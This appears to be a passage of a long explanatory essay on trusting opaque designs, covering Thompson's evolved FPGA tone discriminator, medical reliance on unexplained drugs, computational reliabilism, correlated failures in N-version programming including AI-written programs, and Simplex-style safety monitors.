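*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1996) describes an experiment at the University of Sussex in which a computer search designed a circuit directly on a real chip, without simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that engineers can rewire by writing new settings into its memory. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of it. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours and pass signals on to them. A total of 1,800 bits set the function and connections of all 100 cells. That allows about 10^542 different circuits.

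The task was to distinguish two square waves, signals that jump between a high and a low voltage. One had a frequency of 1 kHz, or 1,000 cycles a second, and the other 10 kHz. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one and at 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the cycles would have made this trivial, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell reacts within about 5 nanoseconds, and one cycle of the 1 kHz wave lasts 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 such cells couldn't do it.

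The search started from 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits and repeated these steps:

1. Write each setting into the chip and play it ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order.
2. Measure the average output voltage during each tone, and score the circuit by how far the averages for the two frequencies differ.
3. Copy the best circuit unchanged into the next generation. Make the other 49 by recombining the settings of high scorers and flipping a few bits at random, 2.7 on average.

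None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, and the best held its output at 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800, the only remaining errors were rapid glitches during one of the tones, and from about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000. The 250,000 tests had taken two to three weeks, during which he worked on something else.

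Thompson then looked for the cells that the circuit needed. A program fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value, and left it fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could influence the circuit's output, yet fixing one of them badly damaged the circuit's performance. He suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic fields.

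The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. The chip had been at about 31°C during the search, give or take five degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output began to flicker during the 10 kHz tone. When he opened all the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip cooled to 23.5°C, the output flickered during the 1 kHz tone.

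Moving the winning circuit to another corner of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model. Researchers have since repeated the task on newer hardware, and *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* presents another evolved circuit that distinguishes tones.

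### A pulse during which nothing happens

In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published an analysis of the circuit. They noticed that the output changed only just after the input dropped from high to low. The circuit therefore responded to how long the input had been high, which is 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 for the 10 kHz tone.

But they could find nothing in the circuit that kept track of the time. A high input breaks the feedback loops in most of the circuit, and within 20 nanoseconds the cells there settle at fixed values, whatever they were doing before. The loop that holds the output doesn't change either. So nothing appears to happen for almost the whole pulse, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, the output is correct for its length.

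Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it. They measured the chip's power consumption, which fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also brought internal signals out to observe them and built a detector on the chip for pulses too short to observe from outside, but found no activity. A simulation of the same logic didn't do the task, and neither did a copy of the circuit built from separate small chips.

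Thompson and Layzell did explain what happens when the pulse ends. One part of the circuit starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds depend on how long the pulse was. Two other parts turn this brief difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced that stage in simulation and found that it depends on the exact delays along certain wires. The puzzling unconnected cells all lie on or next to those wires, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

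Thompson and Layzell did not find out how the chip stores the length of the pulse. They ruled out hidden signals and the chip's own heating, among other explanations. They guessed that electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip that no circuit diagram shows.

They also worried about a danger that the search could not have detected. Even a simple circuit can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, perhaps permanently, without any outside disturbance. Thompson's tests lasted five seconds, and his equipment reset the chip before each one, so a circuit that went wrong after an hour of continuous running would have got a perfect score in every generation.

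The analysis led Thompson and Layzell to conclude that the circuit's behaviour was very unlikely to change over time. Each time the input goes high, it forces the cells back to the same fixed values, so trouble in the logic cannot build up over an hour or a month. To support a similar claim by observation alone, for example that the circuit changes its behaviour less than once in ten years, someone would have to watch it run correctly for about 30 years.

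Their argument has a gap, though. Something in the chip changes during the pulse while all the logic values stay fixed, and nobody knows what it is. The circuit responds correctly to single pulses, which suggests that little carries over from one pulse to the next. But resetting the logic won't help if that unidentified part ages.

### Which changes matter

A track record supports relying on a design in similar conditions, but it doesn't show which conditions count as similar. Two chips with the same part number are interchangeable for an ordinary digital design, because engineers follow rules that make small differences between chips irrelevant. Thompson's search followed no such rules. Knowing that the circuit depended on delays and stray charge would give someone reason to expect trouble on a new chip, which its perfect scores alone would not.

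Suppose a new site differs from the old one in 20 conditions, such as temperature, supply voltage, humidity and the colour of the cabinet. If each condition has two settings, there are 2^20, or about a million, combinations. To support a failure probability below 1 in 100 for every combination, each would need 299 tests without a failure, or about 314 million tests in all. If an engineer knows that only three of the conditions can affect the design, only eight combinations need testing, which takes 2,392 tests.

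Thompson proposed a way to manage without an explanation. He would run the search on about ten chips from different batches at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and keep only circuits that worked on all of them. This would probably make the circuits much more robust. But he chose temperature and voltage because he knew how transistors work, and someone with no idea of the mechanism would not know what to vary.

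Using a design can change the conditions it depends on. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were at risk and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The rating was accurate because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, it would have taken away the treatment that made the predictions accurate. More correct predictions under the old policy would not have revealed this danger, but a brief explanation of why they were correct does.

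### Aspirin and ether

Doctors have long used medicines that they could not explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not show until 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. Patients who took it for a headache in 1950 had good reason to, because it had already relieved headaches for millions of people.

Knowing how aspirin works helped doctors with questions they could not have settled by watching it relieve headaches. Aspirin permanently disables an enzyme in platelets, the cell fragments that start a blood clot. Platelets can't make a new enzyme, so the effect lasts until the body has replaced them, which takes about ten days. A surgeon who knows this can see that stopping aspirin the night before an operation is too late. Ibuprofen temporarily blocks the same part of the enzyme, so a patient who takes it first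 may get no protection against clots from her aspirin. Researchers could not have discovered this interaction from records of people who took aspirin alone.

Observation also came before theory in other cases. Around 1950, Lawrence Craven, a family doctor in California, was already recommending aspirin to prevent heart attacks, after noticing that patients who chewed aspirin gum after a tonsil operation bled more than usual. In the early 1980s, statistics linked aspirin in children with flu or chickenpox to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that Vane's discovery had given no reason to expect.

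General anaesthetics are a harder case for the view that reliance requires an explanation. Surgeons have used ether since 1846. Researchers now know several of the proteins that anaesthetics act on, but they still cannot fully explain how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Patients rely on them partly because they have an enormous record of use, and partly because an anaesthetist monitors each patient's breathing, heart and blood oxygen throughout and can adjust the dose.

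In 1960 two Australian doctors, Michael Denborough and Richard Lovell, reported on a young man with a broken leg who was more afraid of the anaesthetic than of the operation, because ten of his relatives had died after being given ether. The excellent general safety record of anaesthesia was no guide to that family's risk. Researchers later found that certain inherited mutations make muscle cells release calcium uncontrollably in response to some anaesthetic gases, so that the muscles stiffen and the body overheats. Anaesthetists can now ask about family history, test relatives, choose a drug that doesn't set off the reaction, and keep an antidote in the operating theatre. These precautions depended on understanding one way in which ether kills, but didn't require knowing why it makes people unconscious.

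### When the believed mechanism is wrong

Russo and Williamson (2007) argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* that to establish a cause in medicine, researchers normally need evidence that the supposed cause and effect go together and evidence that some mechanism could explain why. For example, people who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than people who don't, because more of them smoke, but no mechanism leads from carrying a lighter to a tumour.

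How demanding this is depends on what counts as evidence of a mechanism. In *Mechanistic evidence*, Illari finds the thesis ambiguous about which mechanism people need evidence of, and how much evidence they need. She defends two weaker versions and rejects the stronger ones. On a weak reading, good evidence that some mechanism exists may be enough, even if its details are unknown. A large randomised trial could then provide both kinds of evidence. If researchers gave lighters to a randomly chosen half of a group, cancer rates in the two halves would stay about the same. If they gave out a drug in this way and the treated half did much better, something about the drug must have helped.

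The philosopher Alex John London defended the use of opaque AI in medicine in 2019. He argued that people expect experts to explain their decisions because they have fields like structural engineering in mind. An engineer can explain why her bridge will stand because the physics of bridges is well understood. Medicine's theories are much less reliable than its best trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never reach the market, although their developers usually had a plausible theory of why they should work. Half of those that reach the large final trials fail there.

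London's strongest evidence is that treatments have harmed patients when doctors wrongly believed they knew how the treatments worked. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from coming back, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Doctors gave women with advanced breast cancer extremely high doses of chemotherapy, followed by bone marrow transplants, for reasons that also turned out to be wrong. Researchers expected beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to prevent lung cancer, but in a trial, people who took the supplements had higher rates of lung cancer and death.

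London therefore wants regulators to approve an AI system for specific tasks on which its accuracy has been measured, whether or not anyone can explain it. If doctors choose a less accurate system because they can follow its reasoning, some patients will get the wrong diagnosis. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls the idea behind this policy a consistency argument because it holds AI models to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

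Knowing how a drug works may do little to show whether it will help patients. In early 2020, the company BenevolentAI used its AI software to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. As Durán recounts, its researchers expected baricitinib to hinder the virus's entry into cells and to calm inflammation. Critics replied that it would also block interferon, which the body uses to fight viruses. Both arguments were reasonable, but they led to opposite predictions. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, which reported in 2022, about 12 per cent of hospital patients who got baricitinib died, compared with 14 per cent of those who did not.

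When a theory and a good trial disagree, London is right that people should believe the trial. His rule is less helpful when there is no trial of the case at hand. He accepts that patients in a clinic often differ from those in trials, and that doctors have to judge how age or other illnesses will change a drug's effect. They can't judge this from the trial result alone. They also need some idea of how the drug works, and how useful that idea is depends on how well it has predicted things before. The theory behind radical mastectomy made a clear prediction that nobody tested properly for decades. Thompson and Layzell tested their explanation by changing the delays in their simulation, and saw the effect it predicted.

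### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the steps that bear on whether its result is right. It is *essentially* opaque if she could never know them all, given the kind of being she is. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) count a person as knowing the steps only if she has access to them and could check them within a human lifetime and with a human memory.

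On this definition, opacity depends on the person and can change. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof are open to everyone, but nobody could check them all by hand, so they are essentially opaque. The tone circuit was more opaque in 1996 than in 1999, and no human limitation prevents someone from finding the missing piece. Julian Newman, whom Durán and Formanek criticise, thinks opacity in software is mostly a symptom of bad engineering, because well-built programs consist of parts that people can check separately. He may be right about programs that people write, but a search that scores only performance does not select for parts that can be checked this way.

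Durán and Formanek's answer to opacity is *computational reliabilism*. It adapts a theory by Alvin Goldman, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's illustration is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next will be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine was luck. In the same way, someone is justified in believing the result of a simulation if the simulation is reliable, even if she can't follow it. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for its reliability:

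- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- agreement between models built in different ways
- a history of successes and failures with similar methods
- the knowledge of the experts who built it and use it

Durán later extended the theory to machine learning. He sorts the evidence into three types: the algorithm's technical performance, how well it incorporates established science, and whether its results survive debate and testing by the wider community. He also says reliability is a tendency to be right, which a good track record alone does not prove.

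Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored about 95 per cent. When they retrained it on random labels, it did no better than guessing, so the original network had evidently found a real difference between the two sets of pictures. Critics suspected that the difference was a slight smile on the non-criminals' faces. Durán objects that the categories had no connection with anything known about crime, so the score gave no reason to believe that a person with a certain face was a criminal.

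Looking inside a design can refute a claim about it, even where it could not have established the claim. Durán thinks that looking inside the network would not have helped, because it is circular to justify an output using the functions that produced it. This is true of a justification that only repeats the calculation. But someone who had looked inside and found that the network measured the corners of the mouth would have had an excellent reason to reject it.

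### Where the chain ends

Computational reliabilism has its own problem with circularity. A simulation can be no more reliable than the random number generator it uses, and the tests of that generator have to be reliable too. Goldman's theory stops this regress by making justification depend on whether the process is in fact reliable, not on whether anyone can show it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) says one attraction of the theory is that reliability can be described without first assuming notions such as knowledge. But an inspector who has to approve a reactor program needs reasons to believe it is reliable. Durán and Formanek therefore require reasons for trusting each source of evidence, and admit they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends.

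For many designs, this matters less than it seems, because the chain can end in something open to doubt as long as the evidence doesn't come from the design being judged. Thompson's equipment controlled which tone was played, so the right answer was set before the circuit responded. He read the output on an oscilloscope, which would have shown a wrong voltage as accurately as a right one. Either instrument could have been faulty, but anyone could check them against others, and neither depended on the circuit.

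Verification is circular when the only way to check an output is to use the same design, or another one built from the same data. This can easily happen with a system that predicts the climate in 2100 or grades arguments that no person can follow. Agreement between two such systems supports their answer only as far as there is evidence that they would make different mistakes, and that evidence has to come from cases where someone knows the answer.

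Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that reliability depends on the user as well as the computer. In their example, a robot searches buildings for dirty bombs and labels what it detects, perhaps with "door, 100%". A developer knows that this number is only the program's own score and may be wrong, while a police officer new to the robot may take it as certain. The same output leads to sound beliefs in one person and unsound ones in the other. They also point out that the theory sets no threshold for reliability. Being right more often than wrong might be enough for some purposes but not for finding bombs, so they want the threshold to depend on how serious an error would be. Most users can't assess any of this themselves and would have to rely on certification by people who can.

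These objections call for additions to the theory, as Schmidt and Blatt intend. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises a more basic objection, that people can't assess an artefact's reliability without considering its internal features. Durán's own examples support this. He thinks BenevolentAI's suggestion deserved more belief than the same suggestion from a program that only found patterns in data, because the company's software included known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs. Knowing that the software included these relationships is knowledge of mechanism, though not of every step in the computation. Without such knowledge, computational reliabilism has to rely mainly on the track record, and the reference class problem returns because someone has to decide which past uses resemble the next one.

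Durán describes Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, as successful in the United States but only locally reliable, because in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. The comparison is imperfect, since the local doctors may sometimes have been wrong and reporters found that IBM had exaggerated the system's success in the United States. But a hospital in Seoul could not have learned from American results alone whether Watson would suit its patients.

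### What partial explanation can do

People seldom need a complete explanation. Thompson and Layzell never found out how the chip stored the length of a pulse, but they explained the role of the unconnected cells and mostly settled whether the circuit would suddenly change its behaviour. For the second result, they needed only the fact that a high input resets the logic. Someone analysing an opaque design can look for facts of this kind first. For instance, if she can show that a program keeps no data from one use to the next, she can rule out every failure that depends on a long history of use, even if she doesn't understand the rest of the program.

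Knowing how a design fails can also make a simple safeguard possible. If a circuit's only serious failure is getting stuck, a timer that restarts it may be enough, and the timer can be simple enough to prove correct.

Tools that explain single outputs are easier to apply but give weaker knowledge. Durán describes LIME, a program that approximates a complicated model with a simple one for inputs close to a given case. If an algorithm has diagnosed a patient with flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted in favour of the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it. A doctor can compare this with what she knows about flu, and will notice if the diagnosis depended on the hospital's name.

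A local explanation of one case may not hold for the next. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two sensors, A and B, reads high. Raising B turns the alarm on when A is low and off when A is high, so a high B would count in favour of an alarm in a local explanation of the first case and against it in the second. Both explanations are correct for their own case, but an engineer who had seen only the first would make the wrong prediction once A went high.

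In the pneumonia case, a model that people could read was more useful. Rich Caruana and his colleagues, who had found the problem with asthma, preferred a somewhat less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and correct it. London objects that the original network worked properly, because it predicted who would die under the usual treatment, and that nobody should have used it to decide who needed treatment. He is right about the network, but a hospital could easily have used it that way, and would have needed either a readable model or a trial on real patients to discover the mistake.

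An engineer who wanted to use Thompson's circuit today could test it on each chip, keep the temperature between about 26 and 36°C, and stop worrying that its behaviour might change after an hour. She still couldn't promise that it would work in ten years, because nobody has identified which part of the circuit would have to last.

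## Whether several imperfect checks add up

An engineer with only modest evidence for an opaque design can add a second design or a second check and hope that the two together are good enough. Suppose a reactor has two shutdown programs, each of which fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Either can stop the reactor, so it is in danger only when both fail on the same demand. If the failures are *independent*, meaning that a failure of one program doesn't change the chance that the other fails, this happens on 1 demand in a million. If the programs fail on exactly the same demands, it happens on 1 in 1,000, and the second program adds no protection.

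Multiplying failure probabilities is tempting because it turns figures that are practical to test into very small ones. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three versions of a control program that vote on every output, so that the result is wrong only if at least two versions are. If each version fails on one execution in a million and the program runs once a second, the chance of a wrong result within an hour is about 1 in 93 million when failures are independent, but about 1 in 280 when the versions always fail together.

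### Twenty-seven programs for one missile

Engineers call this method N-version programming. By the mid-1980s, aircraft and railways already used it, and its supporters expected that teams working separately would rarely make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this expectation in 1984 and published the results in a journal in 1986.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports an experiment in which 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program reads radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different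 set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Then all 27 programs ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent of the total. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a California program failed on all of them too. If those two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

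Some of these failures occurred because different students made the same mistakes. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds. Other coincident failures came from mistakes in unrelated parts of the programs that caused errors on the same inputs.

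Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They said it measured only a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that their own, more disciplined experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They added that the UCLA study that supposedly contradicted theirs had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures were independent, and that its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programs little room to differ.

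The best evidence in the reply comes from a NASA team that included John Kelly, one of the critics. The team ran the same kind of test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. All of these experiments used students, and professionals might do better. But the one programmer at Irvine with more than ten years' professional experience had failures that coincided with those of a Virginia student who had none.

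Knight and Leveson's data show that extra versions can help, and they did not conclude otherwise. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1. Results varied widely around these averages. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

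### Hard inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee at NASA had already worked out why separate teams should be expected to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that people might write to the specification that would fail on x. Two teams that work separately each draw a program at random from this imaginary population, so the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². In use, x is also random, and the chance that both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs. By the definition of variance,

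average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the product of the two failure probabilities. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally hard.

For example, suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, each version independently has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on a hard input, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 uses. Two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000 uses. Multiplying their failure rates would have given 1 in a million. The difference, 0.000099, is the variance of the failure probability across inputs. If the first version fails, the input must be hard, so the second version's chance of failing on it is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000.

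Adding more versions reduces the risk of failure, but more slowly than it would if versions failed independently. If any one of three versions can shut down the reactor, all three fail together on 1 use in 100,000, so the third version cuts the risk to a tenth, rather than the thousandth expected if failures were independent. A majority vote reduces the risk less. On a hard input, at least two of three versions fail with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so the vote fails on 2.8 uses in 10,000, compared with 10 for a single version. On inputs that defeat more than half of all versions, voting makes failure more likely. If an input defeats 60 per cent of them, a vote of three gets it wrong 65 per cent of the time, and a vote of a thousand almost always gets it wrong.

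Teams can work completely independently and still write programs that fail together. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot infer that two versions, each with a probability of failure on demand of 10^-3, make a pair with a probability of 10^-6. They have to measure the pair. When the required reliability is extreme, that testing would take impossibly long, just as it does for a single program. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 10^5 hours and fail together once in 10^7 hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. A tester who took this as proof of independence would expect a joint failure only once in 10^10 hours, when the true rate is a thousand times higher.

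### Different methods

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller asked what happens if the teams are made to work differently, for instance in different programming languages or with different ways of testing. An input that is hard for people using method A may then be easy for people using method B. In Littlewood and Miller (1989), *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, the variance becomes a covariance:

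chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

A covariance can be negative, so two versions can in theory do better than independence. Suppose each method has its own hard 1 per cent of inputs, each of which again defeats a version one time in ten:

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both versions fail on |
|---|---|
| all | 1 use in 10,000 |
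| half | 1 use in 20,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 use in a million |
| none | no uses |

Engineers rarely know which row of the table describes their system. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify a claim of negative covariance for a real system. A different method can also be worse, and its own failures can outweigh the benefit of variety. Airbus used different software versions in the A320 family, but Boeing decided against doing so for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements.

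### Forty-eight programs by AI

The cost of writing every program several times kept N-version programming rare. AI has removed most of that cost, and in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to five coding tools, running 23 models between them, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

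Most of the faulty programs went wrong on the same two conditions, which check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

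Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider their results the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents, because a vote of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because one program failed 10,469 times while the other 47 averaged only 173 failures, and voting is very good at overriding a single program that bad. Nearly a third of all possible groups of three still failed, on about 416 inputs each, evidently because a majority of their members had made the same mistake about circles.

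Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 12 models, 224 programming problems and five languages. They first discarded programs that failed basic tests. By their measure, the average reliability of a single program was 0.88, and a vote of five raised it to 0.91. This increase was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24 per cent. Asking a model for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

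None of the 12 models is close to the best models of late 2026, so the success rates are out of date. The finding that failures are correlated may hold for longer. In the study, the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, but different attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests.

These results matter most where one AI system checks another's work. Say an AI writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are faulty, and a second AI reviews them. On a standard collection of faulty programs, the reviewer misses 5 per cent. At that rate, 5 of the faulty programs should get through. But if 30 of the 100 contain a misconception that the reviewer shares, it will pass those 30 and about 4 of the others. The user needs to know the reviewer's miss rate on *this* writer's mistakes. She can estimate it by taking faults discovered in other ways, such as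 through a proof, a measurement or a complaint, and counting how many of them the reviewer had passed. The same applies to tests that an AI writes for its own program, and to the old shortcut of running two versions side by side and assuming that they are right whenever they agree.

All of this also assumes that nobody chooses inputs to exploit the faults. The two Lean checkers that accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had unrelated bugs. One file triggered both, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

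### A simple channel beside an opaque one

Multiplying probabilities can be valid even if the failures are correlated. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, 2012) describes one such case, a safety system with two channels, either of which can trigger a shutdown. One channel is complicated and certainly has faults. The other is so simple that it may have none, perhaps because someone has proved it correct. Let p be the complicated channel's probability of failure on demand (pfd), and let q be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. Then the chance that both fail on the next demand is at most p × q.

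The argument takes three steps:

1. If the simple channel is perfect, it never fails, so both can fail only if it is imperfect. That has probability q.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails on every demand that defeats the complicated channel. Both then fail whenever the complicated channel does.
3. The complicated channel fails on the next demand with probability p, whether or not the simple one is imperfect. The simple channel's perfection was settled when engineers built it, and doesn't depend on which demand comes next.

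The third step would be invalid for two ordinary probabilities of failure on demand, because whether each program fails on the next demand depends on how hard that demand is. Some demands may be hard for both programs, but whether a program has a fault somewhere doesn't depend on the demand.

Suppose 100 power stations all use the same opaque program, which fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Each station also has its own simple channel. One of these channels is faulty in the worst possible way, and the other 99 have no faults. Then 99 stations are safe on every demand, and one fails on 1 demand in 1,000. The average failure rate across the 100 stations is 1 in 100,000 demands. Showing that rate by direct testing would take 100 times as many demands as showing a rate of 1 in 1,000 for the opaque program.

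This is also why con-leche, the Lean checker with a soundness proof, adds more than another unproved checker would. The formula doesn't help with two opaque channels, because the chance that an opaque design has at least one fault is usually close to 1, so multiplying by it barely changes the result.

The value of q has to come from judgement, like the 90 per cent confidence in a fault-free program that conservative Bayesian inference starts from. An assessor's doubts about p and q may also be connected. If both channels rest on the same wrong specification, both may be useless at once. Littlewood and Rushby suggest setting aside a probability C for this and assuming that both channels then always fail, which gives

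C + (1 − C) × p × q.

If p × q is 1 in 100,000 and C is 1 in 10,000, the total is about 11 in 100,000, and the shared mistake accounts for 10 of those 11. More work on either channel would be of little use until someone had checked the specification.

### Handing over control

A reactor's safety system acts only in an emergency, but many opaque designs have to control something all the time. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed an arrangement for this called *Simplex*. A complicated controller runs the machine because it performs better than the backup, a simple controller that engineers can verify. A monitor, also simple, checks the machine and switches control to the backup while the backup can still keep the machine safe.

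Suppose a learned network drives a vehicle at 20 metres a second towards a parked lorry, and the simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, which is 40 metres here. The monitor also has to allow for what the vehicle could do before the next check. If it checks ten times a second and the network can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, the vehicle may cover another 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres a second between checks. It would then need 41.2 metres to stop, so the monitor has to take over whenever the gap is below about 43.2 metres.

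The proof that this works is by induction, like the one for the adder. At the first check, the simple controller can still stop the vehicle in time. The monitor leaves the network in charge only if the controller will still be able to do so at the next check, whatever the network does in between. So the controller can stop the vehicle in time at every check, and the vehicle never hits the lorry. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so the network can have billions of learned numbers or change every night.

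The proof depends on the brakes, the road and the sensors. On a wet road that limits braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the vehicle would need about 84 metres to stop, and the monitor would act far too late. Engineers need to understand all three well, which is usually much easier than understanding the network. If the network and the monitor share a sensor, one fault can make both fail, and the argument from Littlewood and Rushby no longer applies.

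A monitor can also do damage by acting when it shouldn't. If it detects a lorry that isn't there and brakes hard on a freeway, the car behind may hit the vehicle. The network can't prevent this, however well it drives, because the monitor can overrule it. Making the monitor quicker to brake reduces the risk of missing a real obstacle but increases the risk of braking for no reason.

### When there is nowhere safe to go

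Simplex and the two-channel argument both need a safe state that the simple part can reach. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turn red if the programs disagree. On the Airbus A310, the wing's slats and flaps disconnect if two programs disagree, and the crew can still land without them. An aircraft's main flight controls can't disconnect in mid-air, so the safe state has to be a simpler way of flying. A reactor needs cooling for days after it shuts down, so shutdown alone isn't a safe state.

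The monitor also has to detect danger while there is still time to act. This is easy for the pixelated amplifier. A small circuit can measure how much power leaks into the neighbouring channel and switch to a conventional amplifier when the leakage gets too high, though this loses some efficiency. It may be impossible for a program that diagnoses patients, because a monitor that could detect every wrong diagnosis would have to be able to determine the correct one.

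Driving is somewhere in between. A simple monitor can measure the distance to a lorry, but it can't easily detect that a road is closed. According to Waymo, the cars that drove into the construction zone near Burlingame didn't hit anything, so a monitor that only measured distances might never have taken over.

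## What verification cannot establish

A monitor that measures distances can work perfectly while the car drives into a closed construction site, because the monitor's specification omits closed roads. No proof about the monitor would reveal the omission. Even with a complete specification, it is logically impossible for a single method to determine whether any given program is correct, and some questions have definite answers that would take too long to find.

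### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no program can correctly judge what every other program does. A short version of the argument uses the property of adding two numbers correctly. Suppose someone has a checker that takes the text of any program, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether that program adds correctly. A programmer could then write a program D, which does the following with any two numbers it receives:

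1. It runs the checker on D's own text. (A program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text, and programmers write such programs for fun.)
2. If the checker answers "yes, D adds correctly", D outputs 0.
3. If the checker answers "no", D adds the two numbers and outputs the sum.

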